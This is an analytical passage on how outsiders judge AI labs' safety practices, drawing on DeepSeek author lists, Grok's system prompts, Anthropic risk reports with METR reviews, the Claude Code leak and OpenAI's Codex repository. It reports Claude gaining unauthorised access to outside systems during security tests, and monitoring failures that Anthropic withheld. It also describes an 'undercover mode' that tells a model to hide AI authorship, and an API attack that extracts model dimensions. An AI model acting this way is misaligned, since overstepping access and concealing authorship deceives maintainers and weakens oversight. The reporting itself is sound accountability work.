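DeepSeek also puts an asterisk next to the names of people who have left. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counted ten such names among nearly 300 contributors, or about 3%. But at least three of the ten (Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo) belonged to the "Key Team", Zegart and Johnston's name for the 31 people who worked on all of the first five papers, so DeepSeek had lost at least about a tenth of that group. KrASIA adds that at least five key researchers had left since mid-2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai.

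Comparing successive author lists can show roughly when someone left. Chengda Lu and Guanting Chen have no asterisk in *DeepSeek-V4* but have one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, so they probably left between the two papers. Wang, Ruan and Guo no longer appear among the later paper's research and engineering authors. An asterisk seems to mark someone who worked on that particular model and then left, so the asterisks in one paper don't cover earlier departures. To measure turnover, an analyst has to follow each name from paper to paper, though someone who disappears without an asterisk may just have moved to another project.

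### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston mainly wanted to know where DeepSeek's researchers had come from. They looked up all 223 authors in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers and the people who wrote them. They found profiles for 211 and affiliation histories for 201.

| Career history | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Chinese institution | 197 | 98% |
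| Chinese institutions only | 111 | 55% |
| At least one US institution | 49 | 24% |
| Currently at a US institution | 15 | 7% |

A study published by the Hoover Institution concluded that China can now train world-class AI researchers by itself, and that the United States trains others who then leave. It argued that export controls and spending on computing therefore can't secure America's lead, and that the United States must compete harder for foreign talent and improve its own schools. Hoover's summary of the study warns that visa limits on Chinese students could backfire by pushing China to train more of its own.

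The last row of the table should have raised doubts, because it lists 15 authors of DeepSeek's papers as working at US institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company. OpenAlex probably confused people who share a name. It matches names to people automatically and acknowledges that its matching isn't perfect. *Effect of Chinese characters on machine learning for Chinese author name disambiguation* notes that Chinese names are especially difficult to match because so many people share them.

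College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* is instead based on a manual search of researchers' own web pages and profiles. Several of its results are hard to reconcile with the careers that Zegart and Johnston describe.

| Person | Career according to OpenAlex data | Education according to College Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | Several moves between China and the United States | Both degrees at Zhejiang University |
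| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica, an optics society | University of Science and Technology of China, then a PhD at Tsinghua |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Started in the United States, then moved to China | Both degrees at Peking University |
| Peiyi Wang | Moved to the United States and stayed | Tianjin University, then a PhD at Peking University |

Some of these researchers may have spent time abroad without earning a degree there. But Xie's record appears to belong to an optics researcher with the same name, and Wang seems unlikely to have stayed in the United States while being a core contributor to R1 in China.

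Adding a stranger's papers to a researcher's profile usually adds institutions, so the study probably overstates how many DeepSeek researchers had been to the United States. For 31 of the 49 researchers with a US connection, it lasted only one year, which a single wrongly matched paper could produce. The finding that China trained most of the team is therefore probably sound, and the true share may be higher. College Towns found degrees for 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, all from universities in mainland China or Hong Kong.

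The claims about experience are less secure. Zegart and Johnston dispute that DeepSeek's researchers were young and untested, partly because their median h-index was 7, compared with 6 for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. (A researcher with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each.) They also describe the 49 people with US connections as among the most accomplished, with an average of 101 publications, compared with 61 for the whole group. A profile that mistakenly combines several people would tend to list more publications and more US institutions, so errors alone could produce this pattern. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that errors that specialists know how to handle can now delay a grant or trigger a review of foreign influence.

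A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors of seven papers and gives almost the same share with purely Chinese careers, 53.5%. But it has histories for only 271 of them, so the share of authors with missing data rose from 10% to 24%. The update also reports that the Key Team still had 31 members, now on all seven papers. Under the original definition, every member would have had to work on both new papers, but Fuli Luo, one of the original 31, is not among V4's research and engineering authors. The update probably defines the team differently, so changes in the team's figures are hard to interpret.

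Even with better name matching, the update could not support the argument that the United States is failing to keep researchers. It reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but they were all in the sample because they had worked on papers for a Chinese company. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America, 900 stayed and DeepSeek hired 50 of the 100 who returned, a study of DeepSeek's authors would find that all 50 went back, although the United States had kept 90% of the group. Measuring how many stay requires choosing the researchers before knowing where they will end up. Carnegie Endowment (2025) did this by returning to a sample of 675 top researchers from a 2020 study and updating the records of where they worked.

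## Checking safety practices from outside

Job adverts and author lists give a rough idea of how many people a lab assigns to safety, but not of whether it keeps its safety promises. To check that, outsiders compare the lab's promises with what it has documented and what it seems to do.

### Promises, documents and practice

Labs make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous abilities a lab will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Here, "documentation" means a lab's account of what it did, such as a system card, and "practice" means what it actually did.

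| | Where outsiders can look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Frameworks, pledges and statements, including old versions | The wording may be vague, and the lab can change it |
| Documentation | System cards, risk reports, published instructions to a model | The lab chooses what to include |
| Practice | The model's answers, incidents, public code, findings of outside evaluators | Most of it happens in private |

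How much a lab documents doesn't show whether it kept its promises, because it can honestly report breaking one or keep one without documenting it. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5, for example, was good evidence that Google was slow to publish its safety test results, but weak evidence that it was slow to run the tests.

### Grok's published instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its chatbot before the user's first message. Rewriting the prompt can change the bot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok after two embarrassing incidents in early 2025.

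In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The reasoning Grok displayed included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed a recently hired employee and said the company had removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. The Decoder reported that xAI also promised to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

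Outsiders could easily check the first promise by seeing whether the prompts appeared, but they had no direct way to check the other two.

The prompts did appear, and people read them closely. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". By 7 July the published prompt had new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, compared this with the version from two months earlier, which had only an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Hansen considered the new version more aggressive and thought it explained why Grok's answers had moved to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

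On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The technology site eWeek reported that xAI deleted the new "politically incorrect" line but kept the one about media bias. xAI also paused the bot's replies that evening. It seemed obvious that the deleted line had caused the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation on 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement that an update to "an upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. This code, which ran before the language model received the conversation, had accidentally brought back some retired instructions. xAI's engineers had looked for the cause by removing instructions and watching how the answers changed. They blamed three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending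 politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which made it echo extremists.

The timing in xAI's account fits the public record. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would have ended at 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern). Czopek notes that Grok disowned its earlier posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern. This supports xAI's claim about when the bot malfunctioned but doesn't show which change was responsible, since xAI had changed the published prompt only a day or two before it changed the hidden code.

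The published prompts couldn't settle the question. The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "tell it like it is" sentence appeared nowhere in their history. xAI may have retired the sentence before it started publishing prompts, or the sentence may have belonged to a part of the system that xAI never published. Either way, people who had studied every line on GitHub had not seen all the instructions Grok was following on 8 July. They had assumed that the text in the repository was the text the bot received. Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, so it could be out of date even for the parts it covered.

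xAI soon restored the "politically incorrect" line in a version that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This is modest evidence that xAI believed its own explanation of the posts, since it would probably not have restored the line so quickly if its engineers thought the line had caused them.

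Some of Grok's behaviour didn't come from any explicit instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked for the company's views. Willison (2025) examined the 15 July commits meant to stop this, one of which added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Outsiders could see the problem by watching Grok's searches, but would have had no reason to expect it from the earlier prompt alone.

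The repository came up again in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children. According to Grok's posts, xAI was urgently fixing its safeguards. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that xAI had last updated its public safety guidelines two months earlier. The guidelines banned helping anyone who clearly intended to create child abuse material, but told Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women. xAI could have changed private code or fallen behind on updating GitHub, so the unchanged file doesn't prove that it had done nothing. The wording is more damaging because xAI had published it as its own policy.

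### Testing what a prompt change did

A system prompt shows what a company asked for, but measuring its effect requires an experiment. The New York Times ran one using xAI's API, which lets programmers send questions directly to the model. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. This approach can separate the effect of the prompt from changes in the news or in what users were asking.

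The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives an example of Grok's answer changing between prompts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

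The overall results are less one-sided than The Decoder's headline. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), adds that answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on those issues, which omits the shift.

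The smallest lead that "more than half" allows is 21 questions moving right and 14 moving left. If each of these 35 questions had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. For the largest lead the figures allow, 27 to 14, the chance would be about 6%. The tests are therefore good evidence that new prompts changed particular answers, but weaker evidence that they moved Grok to the right in general.

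The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the public bot's slant came mainly from the prompt rather than the model's training.

The experiment required the old prompts, and it couldn't recreate the hidden code that ran on X on 8 July. Nobody could run it for most other labs. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps but leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

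### Counting safety research

Another approach is to estimate how much of a lab's research is about safety by counting its publications. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this with 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic ones to 2021, but DeepMind's page starts only in 2023.

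Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each lab to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

| Lab | Trend in the share of safety work | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rising | It seems to publish fewer, more selective posts |
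| Google DeepMind | Rising slightly | Its list includes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots |
| Anthropic | Falling clearly | Many of its safety posts are on a separate website |

The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, because people in the field usually rank the company first for safety. Finke concluded that this reputation dated mostly from around 2023 and that someone judging by recent output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the labs' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. A reader also pointed out that the count did not include Anthropic's alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

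Finke had already said that the study measured something accurately, but that its connection to what people want to know was doubtful. One problem is that it counts a short blog post and a year-long project equally. Finke suggested counting research papers instead, weighted by number of authors.

Weighting wouldn't solve the larger problem, which several readers raised. Labs publish safety research fairly freely but keep most of their work on making models more capable secret. Take an imaginary lab that completes 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects every year:

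| What the lab publishes on its main site | Safety | Other | Apparent safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All its safety work and a tenth of the rest | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| The same, plus 22 posts about products | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The same, with half the safety posts moved to another site | 10 | 30 | 25% |

The lab's real research is the same in every row. A move from the second row to the last would look like a collapse in safety research, but only the lab's publishing habits would have changed. Anthropic's decline could have the same cause. Finke suggested one version of this, that Anthropic's product teams had simply become more vocal. Finke hoped that successful capabilities research would at least come out after about six months, but a reader replied that the leading labs rarely release it at all. If so, no public dataset can show the true share of safety work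 in a lab's research.

### Risk sections on Hugging Face

On model hubs, documentation is much easier to count, because each model card has a standard place for it. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024. They excluded those with private files or histories and those without a usable model, which left 456,545. Only 15.9% of these documented an evaluation of the model, and 2.2%, or about 10,000, documented risks or limitations.

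The researchers then looked more closely at 7,902 open-source models with fuller records. Developers who reported evaluations were also much more likely to describe risks, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the model's age, size and popularity. Conscientious developers may simply fill in more of the card, so this doesn't establish that testing makes developers aware of risks. Earlier research by Hugging Face found that people considered the risk section the longest and hardest part to complete.

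Among 789 models on the site's main leaderboard, the higher-scoring ones were less likely to document risks, even though developers who can build a strong model should also be able to test it thoroughly. Chakraborti and colleagues think that competing for rank encourages people to neglect what the ranking doesn't measure. They also note that some people game leaderboards by submitting many slightly altered models, and anyone doing that has little reason to write a careful risk section for each.

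These figures are useful as a baseline, but they reveal little about the big labs, whose models are a tiny part of a site full of amateur projects. A model card that discusses risks at all is already in the top few per cent, so including such a discussion is a poor test of a company with hundreds of safety staff. A missing section shows only that nobody wrote about the risks there, and the developer may still have considered them.

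### Comparing versions of a policy

Labs usually publish safety policies as web pages or PDFs, without the public history that GitHub keeps for code. Anyone who wants to track changes has to save dated copies and compare them line by line. Willison (2026) did something similar with Anthropic's published system prompts, using Claude Code to split them into separate files and commit these to a repository with invented dates. GitHub could then highlight how the prompt changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The dates only put the versions in order and are not evidence of when Anthropic edited them.

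A new rating in a safety document can mean that the danger has changed, that the lab has learned more about it, or that the lab has redefined the scale. Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models show all three. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's reading of the second report, compares it with the first, from February. The blogger found that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one, after discovering that a safeguard had had a gap for eleven months. The danger from that gap had existed all along, so the revision reflects what Anthropic learned.

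The rating for automated research, the risk that AI could take over AI development, stayed at "low", so comparing only the ratings would have shown no change. But the blogger thought Anthropic sounded less sure of that rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since February, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to what the company redacts. A statement in August that a model is below the threshold is therefore not directly comparable with the same statement in February. Anthropic's list helps, but a careful reader would still compare the two policies in case the list leaves something out.

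Reports can also change after publication. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report, then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. Anyone quoting the February report should say which version they used.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law

Comparing a system card with the lab's own safety framework tests whether the lab followed its rules. Since the start of 2026, the result can have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

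OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken this law. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

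OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card it had explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. The disagreement is therefore about one type of model:

| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
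|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber risk only | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI's reading clears the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the second row. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That sounds a lot like autonomy, but OpenAI may use a stricter technical standard, and an introduction written in a marketing tone is a poor guide to whether the model meets it.

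A clarification published alongside the model can't show how OpenAI understood the rule before it decided to release the model. Internal records from before the launch could, but outsiders don't have them. The public documents showed that the Midas Project had raised a serious question and that OpenAI's framework was badly worded on an important point, but they weren't enough to prove that OpenAI had broken the law.

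This case also suggests how labs could make their promises easier to check. If a framework states exactly which combination of abilities requires which safeguard, and the system card reports on each one separately, outsiders can compare the two without guessing what the lab meant.

### What the withheld examples showed

People outside a lab rarely find out how accurately they judged its safety. They had a chance to with Anthropic's August 2026 report, because METR reviewed a fuller version than the public could read.

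The public version of Anthropic's report already admitted several mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi devoted separate sections to several of them, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A reader could reasonably have taken these admissions as a sign that the report fairly described the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its models.

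Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), METR researchers who read the internal report, came to a less favourable view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. An outsider who had accepted the report's conclusion would have been right about the level of risk but probably wrong about why it was low. The reason matters because the models are becoming more capable.

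A lab can have a legitimate security reason to withhold detailed examples of how its monitoring failed, because they could help someone evade the monitoring. The withheld examples are therefore likely to make the monitoring look worse than the published ones do, even if the lab is being honest.

Suppose a report describes ten tests of a monitoring system, and the system failed four. The lab removes three of the failures for security reasons, so readers see one failure in seven tests, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. If the lab marks each removal, readers can at least tell that the rate is between 10% and 40%, depending on how many of the three hidden tests were failures. Without the marks, they have no way of knowing that 14% might be wrong.

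METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic later gave METR staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during the publication process. But when a company can veto a review, the public may not hear about one that it blocks.

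Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The company could redact this information but could not stop METR from disclosing that it had. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

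Two cases from one company can't establish how large the gap between public and private evidence usually is, and the gap isn't always important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to outside readers because it lets them rely on the published reasoning, although they have to trust METR that the statement is true.

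Even a lab may not know everything its models have done. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. The first count missed one of the four incidents even though Anthropic had all the records and wanted to publish quickly, so outsiders should treat any public count of a lab's safety incidents as a minimum.

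## How labs limit and shape what outsiders see

Labs know that people read their public code, and they try to control what those readers find. Before publishing, they can remove names from code, hold back papers or choose a format that contains less information. If somebody finds a trace anyway, they can edit it, delete it or call in lawyers. Outsiders seldom see labs take these measures, and the clearest view of one came from a packaging mistake at Anthropic.

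### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a debugging file that should have been left out. Software companies usually compress a program before releasing it, which makes the code very hard for people to read. This file, a source map of about 60 megabytes, let anyone recover the readable original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou posted about it on X, and within hours programmers were copying and studying about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files.

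The leak did not include any model's weights. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the code belonged to the "harness", the software around a model that gives it instructions for using tools and limits what it does. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that the code also had switches for dozens of features that seemed finished but that Anthropic had not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

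Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from a rival vendor, relays a report that the likely cause was a known bug in Bun, the tool that built the package. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, instead blamed a manual release step that the team had not done correctly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

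An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Nolan adds that days before the March leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a model called both "Mythos" and "Capybara". The name Capybara also appeared in the leaked code, and Claude Mythos Preview followed in April.

### Undercover mode

The code also contained a feature called undercover mode. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode*, a vendor's article based on an early analysis of the leak, reports that the mode switched on automatically when an Anthropic employee used Claude Code in a public repository. It then added instructions warning the model "Do not blow your cover" and barring any internal information from commit messages and pull requests.

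The mode kept out codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal project names and the "Co-Authored-By" trailer that Claude Code normally adds. According to finisky, in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the instructions did not tell the model which model it was, so it had no name to reveal. Anthropic's build process removes the whole feature from the version customers get, so nobody could have discovered it by studying the released program.

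This can be read as ordinary protection of trade secrets. In August 2026, agent signatures in OpenAI's public code exposed two model codenames, and undercover mode would prevent that kind of slip. *Inside Claude Code* points out that the mode lets staff test unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without disclosing either. A commenter on Hacker News noted that any user can turn off the credit lines in Claude Code's settings, so in that respect Anthropic's staff got nothing that customers lacked.

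The other reading is that Anthropic was hiding AI authorship from maintainers, who run open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. In January 2026 the Ghostty project began permanently banning anyone who submitted AI-generated code, according to *AI Slopageddon and the Open-Source Contribution Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026). Maintainers with such a rule depend on contributors to disclose their use of AI. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, called the mode "a one-way door" because staff could force it on but not off. Kim thought it was reasonable to hide codenames, but added that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing", as quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

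Protecting trade secrets fully explains why Anthropic would remove codenames, but it explains the missing credit line less well. The usual line includes the model's name and could expose an unreleased model, but Anthropic could have credited only "Claude", which would have kept the secret and still told the maintainer that AI was involved. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. The leaked code doesn't show how often staff used the mode, or whether they used it in any project that restricts AI contributions.

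Undercover mode also distorts counts of AI-signed commits. Anthropic's engineers are probably among the heaviest users of Claude Code, but a search for commit trailers would miss much of what the tool wrote for them in public projects.

### Holding back papers and numbers

A lab can also keep its methods out of the research literature. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

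Delays like this make papers less useful for predicting a lab's next model. DeepSeek's research papers led readers to expect both mHC and Engram in V4, and they were right about mHC. If DeepSeek had held the papers back for six months, V4 would have come out first, and readers could only have used the papers to understand it afterwards.

Labs have also reduced the detail that their APIs return. In 2024 two research teams showed that this detail could reveal part of a closed model's design. A model's last step turns a list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix W:

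z = W h

Here d is the hidden size, one of the fields in an open-weight model's config file. The list z may contain 200,000 scores, but it depends on only d numbers. Suppose that someone collects many such lists and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. However many there are:

rank(Z) ≤ d

The rank is the largest number of columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For a model with gpt-oss-120b's dimensions, the first 2,880 columns could all be independent, but every later one would be a combination of those. The rank therefore stops growing at the hidden size, although rounding blurs this point slightly in practice.

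OpenAI's API showed only the few highest token scores for each answer. But users could raise the score of any token enough to make it appear, so they could reconstruct the full list through repeated queries. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to find, for under $20, that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. Another team, led by Matthew Finlayson, independently estimated it at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Later in 2024, OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

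Some measures add false information to what outsiders can see. The leaked Claude Code source included a setting that inserts descriptions of non-existent tools into the model's instructions. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, explains that these decoys are meant to spoil the data of any competitor that trains a model to imitate Claude. An analyst who recorded the same data could mistake the decoys for features Anthropic planned to release.

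### How OpenAI's Codex repository changed

OpenAI changed how it runs the Codex repository in 2026, and outsiders can now learn less from it.

The first change restricted outside contributions, which OpenAI had generally accepted only for bug fixes. OpenAI's *Updated contribution guidelines* made them "by invitation only". The change is pull request 9933, and GitHub numbers pull requests in order. Number 9393 was merged on 20 January and number 10080 on 28 January, so OpenAI probably proposed the new rule between those dates. By September the rules were apparently stricter. The guidelines in a copy stored by TechDevNotes invite bug reports and feature requests but include the sentence "We do not accept external code".

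This is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted more secrecy, because many projects were struggling with too many low-quality AI-written contributions at the time. Vaughan reports that in the same month cURL closed its bug bounty programme and tldraw began automatically closing all outside pull requests.

The second change matters more to analysts. OpenAI's engineers probably now work on Codex in an internal repository and export finished changes to GitHub. Recent commit messages in the GitHub repository end with "GitOrigin-RevId:" and a 40-character ID. Copybara, a Google tool for copying code between repositories, adds this label by default to record which original commit a copy came from.

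A January remark in OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), a log of changes to Codex, supports this. An engineer explained an upgrade by noting that the "monorepo had drifted forward" and that it and the public code should "move in lockstep". A monorepo is a single repository for many of a company's projects, so OpenAI already had an internal one. The export itself remains an inference. In June, OpenAI still called the GitHub repository "the primary home for Codex open-source development" and did not mention an internal original.

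The starting date is also uncertain. Navigara's *codex — Engineering Performance* (2026) lists the ten highest-scoring commits since the project began. The four dated up to 3 March 2026 don't have the label, and the six from 22 July onwards do. If OpenAI switched once and completely, it did so between those dates. Anyone with a full copy of the repository could find the date by searching for the first commit with the label.

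Studies based on pull requests mainly lose the work done before a change is finished. If engineers write and review drafts internally, they can correct a slip like February's "GPT-5.4" before the public sees it. Outsiders also can't read the comments in which the engineers explain the change to one another.

Exporting can also distort measures of productivity such as Epoch AI's, which divides each change's estimated hours among the days with commits for it. Suppose an engineer spends three days on a change that would take 30 hours without AI:

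| What the public repository contains | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Days of 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commit each day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One exported commit at the end | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

The engineer did the same work in both rows. If OpenAI exports changes as single commits, the share of very productive days would rise even if nobody worked faster. Epoch AI's data ends in mid-June, so this could affect only its last few months, if any.

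The way OpenAI releases code is more likely to have distorted Navigara's later figures. Navigara counted 1,617 commits in September, 64% more than the average for the previous five months. Four of the ten highest-scoring commits appeared under one engineer's name on 19 and 20 September, a weekend. The engineer may have done an unusual amount of work that weekend with AI agents, or OpenAI may have exported several weeks of work at once.

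The export has not stopped every leak. The codenames in agent signatures appeared in OpenAI's public code in August, when the label was already in use on Codex.

### Models under false names

A lab can also release a model anonymously. Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. OpenRouter said the provider "has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview", according to tbreak. Three days later, no company had acknowledged building it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

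When a lab releases a model anonymously, users judge it without being swayed by a famous name, and a poor reception doesn't damage the brand. The lab can also watch how people use an unfinished model before committing to a launch.

Developers trying to identify the company behind Ox Alpha found that it split test prompts into almost the same number of tokens as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. This is a useful lead, but it can't identify the company because labs borrow one another's tokenizers. Others suspected Xiaomi, which had tested models anonymously before.

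In an earlier Xiaomi test, many people wrongly guessed that an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's. After eight days, Xiaomi revealed that it was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to Mentat. DeepSeek was a natural guess because it was then the best-known Chinese lab with a major release pending, but users may have given too much weight to its reputation and too little to the number of other companies that could build a strong model.

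### Deleting what people have already found

Once a trace is public, a lab can only limit how far it spreads. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version of Claude Code and went straight from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, but by then people had copied the source. It then turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to take down copies.

Anthropic's request covered a repository with the leaked code and claimed that most of its forks, the copies other users had made on GitHub, also infringed its copyright. When a copyright owner makes that claim about a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub disables all of them. It had disabled 438 repositories under this rule after an Anthropic request in March 2025 (GitHub, 2025). This time it disabled about 8,100. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) is the best legal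 account, but the figure in its title is the number of repositories, not the number of notices.

Many of these repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Some were forks of Anthropic's official public repository for Claude Code, which holds examples and documentation, and these were taken down too. PiunikaWeb describes a developer whose only change to the fork was an edit to a set of instructions for Claude. Cherny said these removals were unintentional. Within hours Anthropic had narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of the original number. Anyone who collected data from GitHub in the meantime would have found thousands of repositories missing through no fault of their owners.

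The ideas in the code stayed public despite the takedowns. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program's core in another programming language overnight. The result, Claw-Code, was still online when Jenkins wrote about it a month later.

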